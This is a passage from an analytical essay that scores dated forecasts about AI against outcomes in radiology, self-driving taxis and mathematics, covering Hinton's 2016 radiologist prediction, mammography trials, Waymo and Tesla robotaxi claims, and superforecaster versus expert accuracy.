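| Works with patients in a hospital | Open for MAI-DxO: Microsoft has planned a study |
| Patients live longer or recover better | Open: scores on simulated cases cannot show this |

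Microsoft's AI could already diagnose difficult written cases better than an individual generalist before Suleyman made his forecast, so the forecast is only interesting if "medical superintelligence" means more than that. On a stricter reading, the main obstacle is the time needed to test the AI in hospitals. Microsoft released its preprint in June 2025, and *Science* published the later version almost 16 months afterwards, even though the study needed no patients. Researchers running a hospital study have to obtain ethical approval, enrol patients and wait to learn what was wrong with them. With no start date set as of October 2026, Microsoft is unlikely to have results against specialists across ten specialties by November 2027. November 2028 is possible if the study begins early in 2027 and preprints count. The AI may well be good enough by then, but the forecast could still fail if the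 study is unfinished.

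## Radiology: the five-year forecast of 2016

The best-known forecast about medical AI came nine years before Microsoft's, and both dates it gave have passed. In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, predicted that AI would soon outperform radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. According to the podcast Data Skeptic, he was speaking at a conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence.

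### What Hinton said

The fullest record of Hinton's words is in *Is the Singularity Near?*, a page on a website about MRI scanning. He likened radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He called it "just completely obvious that within 5 years" deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, was "going to do better than radiologists" because it would have far more experience. Then he hedged: "It might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

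The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates Hinton's remark into a forecast and a piece of advice. The forecast is that AI will do better than radiologists by November 2021, or perhaps by November 2026. The advice is to stop training radiologists, which follows from the forecast only if hospitals will use the AI, reading images is most of a radiologist's job, and the number of scans does not rise much. Hinton mentioned none of these assumptions. Gans recalls that the two AI researchers on stage with him, Richard Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, did not object.

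Hinton worked at Google at the time and left in 2023 after more than a decade there, according to a young doctor's account in The New Republic. He was therefore not fully independent, though his remark did not promote a Google product. He gave no probability, but if "completely obvious" means 95%, a miss would give him a Brier score of 0.90.

Hinton has since described the forecast in different ways. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*. In a June 2026 interview with Big Technology, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he called it a "bad prediction" and summarised it as saying that radiologists would no longer be reading scans after about five years. This summary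 is a claim about deployment, and is stronger than what he said in 2016. He also remembered the occasion as "just a lecture at a hospital", but he was on stage at a conference, where he mentioned having already said the same thing at a hospital.

The most charitable interpretation of Hinton's forecast is the one from 2025, which requires only that AI read images better than radiologists do. He never specified which images or which radiologists.

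### Breast cancer screening

Breast screening offers the best evidence. Many programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, and their records later show which women had cancer.

The earliest comparisons were reader studies, in which radiologists and a program read the same set of old images. *ESR Essentials*, recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a 2019 comparison, well within Hinton's five years, in which one commercial program outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists. Across reader studies of ordinary mammograms, AI had an average AUC of 0.87 and radiologists 0.81. The AUC is the chance that a reader gives a random image with disease a higher suspicion score than a random image without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

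The advantage disappeared when researchers compared AI with the decisions radiologists had made in real screening programmes, and the two performed about equally well. Radiologists in a reader study know that their answers won't affect patients, and they usually see far more cancers than they would at work, so their scores may not reflect their normal performance.

The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD came closest to testing Hinton's claim. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). This result was "non-inferior", meaning that any shortfall was within a margin the researchers fixed in advance. One radiologist working with the AI found 1.04 times as many as two radiologists.

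The largest randomised trial, MASAI, tested AI as an aid to radiologists. Between April 2021 and December 2022, Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, with two radiologists, or to screening with AI. The program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The main results are in the 2026 *Lancet* paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, and in the ten-year review.

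| Result | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last one. The AI group had 0.88 times as many as the control group (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Since the whole interval was below the limit of 1.20 that the researchers had set, they could conclude that AI did not make screening meaningfully worse, but not that it reduced missed cancers. Using AI also cut the number of readings by 44%.

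The gain in sensitivity needs careful interpretation, because screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but only 0.2 fewer appeared later as interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Results from other countries also show higher detection with AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* summarises a German study of 463,094 women in which radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and called women back for further tests at about the same rate.

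MASAI is strong evidence that AI helps radiologists. It isn't evidence that AI outperforms them, because a radiologist read every mammogram in both groups.

### Whole scans and hard cases

While a mammography program looks for one disease, a radiologist reading an abdominal CT scan has to notice anything wrong in any organ. On 18 September 2026, two months before Hinton's ten years ran out, *Science* published a study of a system that attempts this. The abstract of the study, *RADAR*, describes a model that learned from more than 400,000 CT examinations and their written reports, and covers 146 findings in 18 anatomical structures. Alibaba's DAMO Academy and a hospital in Hangzhou developed the model.

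RADAR's average accuracy was higher than that of 23 of 26 radiologists from 14 hospitals, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), a promotional report whose title begins "Hinton was wrong!" This is the best support for the ten-year version of the forecast, but it comes from a reading test covering one region of the body, and three radiologists, all senior, did better than the system.

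General AI models accept any kind of image, and they have improved quickly from a low base. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India tested them on 50 difficult cases in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025). Radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. About two months later, the lab reported a score of 51% for Gemini 3.0 Pro in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025).

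The 2026 version has 200 cases and also scores confidence. A correct diagnosis with full confidence earns 10 points, an equally confident mistake loses 10, and "I don't know" scores zero. Suppose a model answers every case with full confidence and gets 60% right. It averages 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. A radiologist who gets the same 60% right with full confidence and says "I don't know" on the rest averages 6. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro had nearly caught up with the radiologists. Developers have released newer models since, so the gap may now be smaller or gone.

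*ClinEdge* (October 2026) reported much worse results on 32 real cases. The best of seven systems passed eight, and all seven failed the same eleven, often by missing the same finding in the same image. But doctors had picked each case because they expected it to defeat pattern matching. Such cases reveal weaknesses the systems share, but are little help in predicting how AI would do on a normal day's scans.

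By November 2021, AI could outperform most radiologists at finding one disease under test conditions. By November 2026, it could also outperform most of them on abdominal CT. Nobody had shown that it was better across the whole range of images, so even the ten-year forecast was only partly right.

### Jobs and training places

The advice to stop training radiologists fared worse. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* collected answers from every National Health Service (NHS) radiology department in Britain. The American figures below come from AuntMinnie (2026), Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) and, for the Mayo Clinic, The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*.

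| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists at the Mayo Clinic | about 260 (2016) | over 400 (2025) |
| Qualified NHS radiologists in permanent posts, full-time equivalent | about 3,700 (2020) | 4,513 (2025) |
| US radiology training places | 1,297 (2022) | 1,478 (2026) |
| Applicants per UK training place | about 4 (2013) | 11 (2025) |

The Royal College estimates that the NHS needs another 2,313 consultants (senior specialists), a shortfall of 32%. The college represents radiologists and has lobbied for more of them for over a decade, so its estimate deserves some caution. The growth in posts does not depend on that estimate, and neither does the £362 million that the NHS spent in 2025 on outside companies, extra shifts and temporary staff to get its scans read.

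One figure does give Hinton's view some support. *Match Day 2026* (2026), a blog post by the vendor RT Medical, reports 1,741 applicants for American diagnostic radiology training, down 14% from a peak in 2023. Fear of AI may have put some off. But the main programmes still had 1.6 applicants for every place and filled 98% of their places.

British radiologists take an average of 5.8 years to train. If the NHS had stopped taking trainees after Hinton's talk, it would have stopped getting newly qualified British-trained radiologists around 2022. The number of complex scans that needed a radiologist grew by 5.9% a year between 2020 and 2025, so the advice was wrong for both the five-year and the ten-year date.

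### Why employment kept growing

For most of the decade, medical imaging AI consisted of narrow tools. DAMO Academy built separate programs for cancers of the pancreas, stomach, colon and oesophagus, and its engineer Zhang Jianpeng told 新智元 that each new disease took two or three years of collecting cases, labelling, training and testing. At that rate, one team would need about 300 to 440 years to cover RADAR's 146 findings one at a time.

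A narrow tool can be superhuman without replacing anyone. A stomach cancer program from DAMO, Alibaba's research institute, "significantly outperformed radiologists", detecting 85.1% of cancers on CT and correctly ruling out cancer in 96.8% of people without it, according to the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba also owns. But doctors normally look for stomach cancer with an endoscope, not a CT scan, so the program gives a hospital a new test without reducing its radiologists' work.

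RADAR makes narrowness a weaker explanation from 2026 onwards, at least for the abdomen. General models also accept questions about any finding, though they may not be able to answer them. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) tested five open models on chest X-rays. Two answered "no" whenever asked about a collapsed lung, missing all 432 cases while writing fluent explanations of why the lung was normal. Another found 67% of the same cases. A hospital that saw only an average score over many diseases would not notice the problem.

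Recent data weaken the claim that AI fails when it moves to a new hospital. RADAR's average AUC fell from 0.913 in internal tests to about 0.895 at eight outside centres, so it ranked a healthy patient above a sick one in about 10.5% of pairs instead of 8.7%, a modest loss. A Stanford model called Merlin also maintained its performance on more than 44,000 outside scans, according to AuntMinnie's *AI model shows promise for reading CT scans like a radiologist would*. Both results are averages, so they could hide a large drop on a single disease.

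Hinton says he misunderstood the job. He told Big Technology that he had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who disliked people and only interpreted scans. Such a job is unusual. According to the British census, consultants spend 48% of their time reading and reporting scans, including sessions with trainees, 16% meeting with other specialists about patients, and 10% advising the doctors who order scans.

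But this cannot explain the growth in jobs, because if AI did all the reading and nothing else changed, hospitals would need only about half as many radiologists. Growth in demand for scans makes up the difference. Suppose AI cut reading work on every type of scan by 44%, as it did for mammograms in MASAI. With the number of scans rising 5.9% a year, radiologists would have as much reading as before after about ten years.

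Hinton attributes the rising demand partly to AI itself, which he says makes reading scans cheaper, so doctors order more of them. But in Britain, demand has risen before AI has saved radiologists much work. Among departments that use AI to help interpret images, 13% told the Royal College of Radiologists that it had reduced their workload, 15% said it had increased it, and the rest saw no change. AI therefore cannot have made reading much cheaper there. The college attributes the growth to an ageing population, new screening programmes, guidelines that call for more imaging, and emergency departments that order scans instead of examining patients.

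The remaining explanations are approval, payment and legal liability. Three-quarters of British departments already use AI, so approval can't be the main obstacle to using it with a doctor. Every hospital in Northern Ireland uses it, and no head of department there reported an effect on workload. Whether regulators allow AI to be used without a doctor is a separate question, which the census does not cover. Payment has some support as an explanation, since the college calls funding "a significant barrier" to choosing and installing good tools.

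The effect of liability is harder to test because no figures isolate it. A radiologist who remains responsible for a report has good reason to check the AI's work, and checking takes time. One radiologist told the college that AI slowed down their reading of stroke scans, because they often found it was wrong and then had to explain this in the report. But they would have had to correct the mistakes even if they weren't legally liable, so the example is also evidence about the AI's accuracy.

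British hospitals had AI that radiologists were free to use, but it did not reduce their work enough to offset the growth in scans. The tools that could, such as RADAR, arrived at the very end of the ten years.

### Right direction, wrong date

Hinton now says that he was "way early" and that AI will eventually read nearly all scans, with radiologists consulted in "a few very tricky cases". Progress since 2016 provides some support for this defence. AI went from outperforming most radiologists at one task to outperforming most of them on 146 abdominal findings, and general models became nearly as accurate as specialists on hard diagnoses.

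Hinton expects AI to keep improving because it sees more data than any doctor, but in mammography the gains may be running out. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares an older and a newer version of one commercial program on Norwegian screening data. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave it to about 45% of the interval cancers that radiologists had missed. Four AI systems all reached an AUC between 0.92 and 0.93 on Norwegian data. Some of the missed cancers may be invisible on the image, in which case neither radiologists nor an AI trained on more data could find them.

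The other doubt is whether AI alone will ever be better than AI with a radiologist. In ScreenTrustCAD, the combination found about 6% more cancers than AI alone. In *Large-scale AI-guided liver malignancy diagnosis* (August 2026), AI and radiologists together identified 51 lesions that earlier readings had missed, 15 of them malignant. As long as each finds things the other misses, hospitals have a medical reason to keep both. This is closer to what Hinton expected in 2025, that AI and radiologists would share the work, than to what he said in 2026.

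Junior doctors may also still need to learn to read scans without AI. Xiao Wenbo, who heads radiology at the Hangzhou hospital, told 新智元 that junior doctors using RADAR wrote reports close to a senior doctor's standard but fell back to their old level without it. She wants them to read each scan themselves before they see the AI's answer.

A trial in which AI alone read every scan of several body regions and did at least as well as specialists would be good evidence for Hinton's defence, and could also settle Microsoft's forecast. Employment data could also support his defence. If AI were taking over the reading, British consultants would spend less than their current 48% of working time on it even as scans increased, and hospitals would not be paying others to do it. Scans per radiologist did rise by about 10% between 2020 and 2025, but the NHS more than doubled its spending on outside help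 and temporary staff after 2021, so the rise could have happened without AI.

Hinton's new forecast also has no date, and a prediction that AI will read nearly all scans "in the end" can never be proved wrong. A testable version would be that, by November 2031, AI will issue the final report on most CT scans in at least one national health service without a radiologist reading the scans.

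## Self-driving cars: a decade of promised dates

Forecasts about driving are easier to check than forecasts about reading scans. Driverless cars have carried passengers on public roads for several years, and American developers must report crashes to the government. Developers also gave specific dates, many of which have passed.

The meaning of "self-driving car" has changed since 2018. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who tracks such forecasts every January, recalls in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) that people then meant a car, often privately owned, that would drive wherever its passengers told it to with no further human input. Today they usually mean a driverless taxi. On the industry's scale, a level 4 car never needs a human to take over but may be limited to certain areas and weather, and a level 5 car has no such limits. When Brooks wrote, nobody claimed to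 have reached level 5.

### What developers promised

Brooks keeps a chart of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars by major executives, dating from 2017. Eighteen had deadlines up to the end of 2025, and all eighteen failed. By January 2026, seven years after the oldest deadlines, none of the promised events had happened even late. If the forecasts had been independent and each had a one in five chance of coming true, the chance of all eighteen failing would have been about 2%. But they were not independent, because the executives were all betting on the same technology. Brooks is also a sceptic who chose the examples himself, so the chart cannot show how often the industry as a whole was wrong.

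Developers' more recent promises are narrower and easier to score. The table includes modest ones from Waymo, a sister company of Google, and bolder ones from Tesla.

| Developer | Claim | Deadline | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Open in Austin and Atlanta | 2025 | Met |
| Waymo | Open in five more cities: Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando | 2026 | Number exceeded, with Miami and Dallas among the new cities |
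| Tesla | Start a self-driving taxi service in Austin | 2025 | Started with a Tesla employee in every car |
| Tesla | Run 500 taxis in Austin | 2025 | Tesla cut the target to about 60 |
| Tesla | Open in Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston | 2025 | Missed in all six; three opened in 2026 |
| Tesla | Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, may reach private buyers | 2026 | Open |

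Waymo served five cities at the end of 2025. It had promised ten for the whole of 2026, and by 2 September it served 14, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced the target of 500 cars in October 2025, less than three months before the deadline. By November he was talking about doubling the fleet, which Brooks put at 30 cars. Tesla launched in the six new cities late or not at all. IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026) lists seven cities where Tesla offered rides without a safety monitor in the car by 2 November 2026. The list includes three of the six new cities: Miami, Dallas and Houston.

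Both companies were forecasting about a year ahead or less, so a longer horizon doesn't explain Tesla's misses. Permits explain some of them. Brooks wrote that Tesla apparently could not get permission to run even a supervised service in any of the six cities. But a company can find out which permits it lacks before announcing a date.

Tesla's promise to private buyers is still open. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, objects that owners would not be able to use the Cybercab at all. If Tesla delivers a few Cybercabs before January, it could say it had met the deadline even if no one had a private car that drives itself.

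### Brooks's forecasts of 2018

Brooks published his own dated forecasts on 1 January 2018. He explained in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (2022) that he was reacting to what he saw as immense hype, including fears that truck drivers were about to lose their jobs. Most of the forecasts were predictions that something would not happen before a given year.

| Forecast | Not before | Position in late 2026 |
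|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Correct |
| Such taxis over wider areas in ten major US cities | 2025 | Correct: Waymo passed ten cities in 2026 |
| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Open: Waymo serves 15 metropolitan areas |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere, in part of a major US city | 2032 | Too pessimistic by about eight years |
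| Driverless taxis on every street of Greenwich Village in New York and Cambridgeport in Massachusetts | 2035 | Open |

This format favors pessimists, because a forecast can be wrong only if the event happens earlier than predicted. If driverless taxis had never arrived, Brooks would have had a perfect record. He also gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for his forecasts.

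He judges himself more strictly than the format requires. He forecast that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, and he now calls that "way too optimistic" because their share was still far lower. A late arrival can't contradict a "not before" date, so he evidently treats his dates as rough estimates of when things will happen.

Brooks's biggest error was about driverless taxis that can stop anywhere. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. His two reservations were that remote staff help the cars when they get stuck, and that the cars won't stop in some places where human drivers would. His 2018 wording doesn't mention remote help, but it does require arbitrary stopping places, so a strict judge could leave the question open. Still, he did not expect anything close to this before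 2032.

He made a similar mistake about Tesla. In January 2026 he wrote that the company was "not on a path to becoming a real service" and that taxis without a steering wheel were "years away from any realistic deployment". Eight months later, on 3 September, Tesla began carrying passengers in Cybercabs in Austin, as 苏 (2026) reports in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*. The service is small and could still fail.

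Even with these errors, Brooks was far more accurate than the executives on his chart. They expected self-driving cars within a few years, and he correctly expected a slow start. But he underestimated how fast a well-funded company could expand once its taxis worked in one city.

### Waymo and Tesla in late 2026

Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026). Most of these rides are in California, where Waymo gave about 357,000 a week in September, up by half from a year earlier. The California figure comes from state data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

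Extrapolating the trend would have predicted many more rides. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* noted that weekly rides had grown from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025 and suggested that at this rate they could reach a million by early 2026. The arithmetic was correct, since growing 25-fold in 23 months means doubling every five months. But the next doubling took up to 19 months. At the old pace, Waymo would have been giving about 3.6 million rides a week by November 2026. Brooks had made the opposite mistake and expected too little, so neither caution nor a trend line is reliable by itself.

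Tesla's robotaxi service is much smaller but growing quickly. It started in June 2025 with 10 to 12 supervised cars and now has more than 1,300 vehicles, according to a crowd-sourced count in Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Most operate in Texas and Florida, which restrict driverless cars less than other states do. Tesla reported 380,000 miles without a safety monitor in late July 2026 and over a million by 3 September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). By the end of September the total was nearly two million. On 2 December the company announced ten million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari notes that it did not make clear whether these included supervised driving.

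Tesla also sells a driving system for private cars, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which has 1.74 million active subscriptions. As the name indicates, a driver must still supervise it. The driverless family car that people expected in 2018 has not arrived.

### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

The best evidence that AI drives more safely than people comes from Waymo's own analysis of 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

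Waymo calculates its self-driving cars' crash rate from the crash reports it must file with the federal road safety agency. It counts crashes in which someone was hurt or an airbag opened, regardless of who was at fault, and divides by the miles driven.

To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo counts police-reported crashes involving passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways, and divides that count by the miles people drove there. Because some parts of a city are more dangerous than others, it gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. It also corrects for injury crashes that aren't reported to the police, which the agency estimates are 32% of all injury crashes.

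Crash rates for Waymo and human drivers must count the same thing to be comparable. Waymo counts crashed vehicles per mile, because counting crashes would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A Waymo car that hits somebody else's car after 100 miles has the same record as each of those drivers.

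| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over that distance, but they had about 180. Part of that gap comes from the correction for unreported crashes. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's cars would still have had 74% fewer injury crashes.

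Waymo had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, but only 65% fewer in Los Angeles. The reductions differ mainly because the human crash rate Waymo uses for comparison is much higher in San Francisco. Waymo's own rates were fairly similar in the two cities.

Waymo has an interest in the answer, but it publishes the data, and its researchers have described the method in peer-reviewed papers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, did its own analysis, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. The institute reviewed 736 crashes of automated vehicles and estimated that only 22% were serious enough for a human driver to have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles.

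The comparison does not cover freeways or snow, or adjust for the time of day, though crashes are more common late at night. It gives no separate figure for deaths because Waymo has not driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference.

Waymo's injury figures also look slightly better because its cars often drive with nobody inside to get hurt. In California, 47.9% of its miles between July and September 2026 had no rider aboard. This can't explain much of the advantage, because airbags open in empty cars too and the airbag figures show the same 82% reduction.

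The choice of human drivers is a more serious limitation. The benchmark covers everyone on the road, including drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. Limiting the comparison to newer cars would make little difference. In a study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. But no comparable figures exist for sober, attentive drivers, and Waymo knows of no public data on taxi drivers. The comparison shows that Waymo is safer than the average driver on city streets, but not that it outperforms professionals, which is what superhuman performance would mean in this field.

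### Why "safer than people" came before "anywhere without supervision"

Whether a car drives more safely than people depends on averages, so a situation that comes up once in a hundred thousand miles barely affects the answer unless it ends in a bad crash. But a car that drives anywhere without supervision has to handle every such situation by itself.

The same driving ability can be good enough for a taxi service in a few cities and nowhere near good enough for a car that people own and take anywhere. According to California's data, Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times between July and September 2026, or about once every 200 miles. This is far less often than the "every few miles" that Brooks reported as the common belief, though the count may omit help given to moving cars. A taxi company can handle one call for every 25 rides. But a private car with the same ability and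 no remote staff would strand someone who drives 12,000 miles a year about 59 times a year, or more than once a week.

Remote help can also run out just when many cars need it. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes requested human confirmation that it was safe to cross. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked intersections. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small.

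Other failures come from not understanding what people are doing. Brooks describes a Waymo car that tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck outside his house while a worker was unloading a nine-foot pallet that stuck out into the road. Brooks stood in the car's way. He thought any human driver would have understood the situation and turned around.

One rare event can also shut down a service. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise was running driverless taxis in San Francisco when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. Cruise had not been fully open about its safety problems. General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 and closed it a year later.

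Developers do not always fix a rare problem even when they know about it. Holt (2026) reports in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that several Waymo cars drove into freeway sections closed for construction in May 2026, and that the company stopped its freeway rides. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that Waymo recalled and updated its software to handle closures better before resuming the rides in late July.

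On 5 November three cars drove into another construction zone. The next day one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. On 11 November California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped its freeway rides in every other market too (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). Potter counts this as the second halt of the year (*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The regulator stressed that the problem had continued despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's fixes (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026).

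Waymo says that its construction-zone incidents in November caused no injuries or collisions. They would therefore not have changed its crash rate even if the safety comparison had included freeways. A company can have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still lose permission to drive on freeways.

Rare events also take a long time to measure. If human drivers have r serious-injury crashes per million miles, the chance that an equally safe AI has none in m million miles is e^(−rm). This falls below 5% when rm reaches about 3. With Waymo's human benchmark of 0.21, a developer would need about 14 million miles without one such crash to show that its cars were safer. For an outcome a tenth as common, it would need 140 million. Tesla had driven about two million miles without safety monitors by the end of September 2026. Average drivers would have had 0.4 serious-injury crashes over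 that distance, so even a perfect record would have been very little evidence that Tesla's cars were safer.

Rare situations explain only part of the missed dates. Tesla also lacked permits, and competing with Waymo takes a great deal of money. But regulators withhold permission partly because of rare failures, and the remote staff who deal with those failures make driverless taxis more expensive to run. The executives on Brooks's chart probably saw cars that drove well nearly all the time and assumed that the remaining situations would take a similar amount of work.

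### The forecast for 2030

The independent Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. Their median forecast is that autonomous vehicles will provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

This forecast is about deployment and does not require a car that can drive anywhere. Companies could reach 20% by serving large, warm cities and leaving snowy towns to human drivers. But they would need to keep expanding, and interruptions slow them down. In July and August 2026, while Waymo was returning to the freeways, its California rides averaged about 288,000 a week, 9% fewer than in June. Ridership recovered in September, two months before the next ban.

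## Mathematics: Olympiad gold and the Millennium Prize Problems

An AI that rarely succeeds can still solve a famous mathematical problem, because a proof has to be found only once. Self-driving cars have to cope with every street on every trip, so rare failures held them back for years. The forecasts in mathematics are also easier to compare than those in medicine or driving. In January 2025 a developer named a date for solving a famous problem, and about eight months later a panel of experts gave probabilities for the same kind of event. AI has since solved two such problems.

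### The 2022 tournament

The XPT, the tournament that put the same questions to superforecasters and specialists, ran from June to October 2022. Its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, recruited 169 people, including experts on AI, climate change and nuclear weapons, and rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views.

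By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four were about how well AI would do on particular tests. Three of these tests were benchmarks. MATH contains competition problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long texts. The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for gifted high-school students, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

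| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For Olympiad gold, the superforecasters' Brier score is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. The experts thought gold nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters did, a difference the Brier score understates. A logarithmic score, −ln(p), where p is the probability given to what happened, shows it more clearly, with 3.8 for the superforecasters, 2.5 for the experts and 0.7 for a 50% forecast.

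The same improvement in language models raised all four scores, so the results were not independent, and each group's forecasts were closer to one large mistake than to four. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

Superforecasters had made the same mistake before. Sarma and colleagues describe a contest that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which forecasters predicted scores on MATH and other benchmarks. Superforecasters on Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margins, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. One plausible reason is that they had earned their reputation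 on geopolitical questions, where expecting little to change is usually right.

The problem is not permanent. Forecasts of 2025 scores on FrontierMath, a much harder benchmark, were basically right, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

### Equal accuracy overall

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the third percentile of participants.

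The experts did better on AI, so they must have done worse on other topics, and climate technology was one of them. Both groups overestimated progress there, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

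The AI experts and climate experts were different people, but both groups expected faster progress in their fields than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI experts' better scores may therefore reflect experts' general optimism about their own fields as much as any knowledge of language models.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and continuing the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly, where such rules are hard to beat. But rules that win a tournament on average can still fail on the questions people most want answered. On Olympiad gold, predicting no change would have meant a forecast of 0% and a Brier score of 1.00, worse than either group's.

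The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

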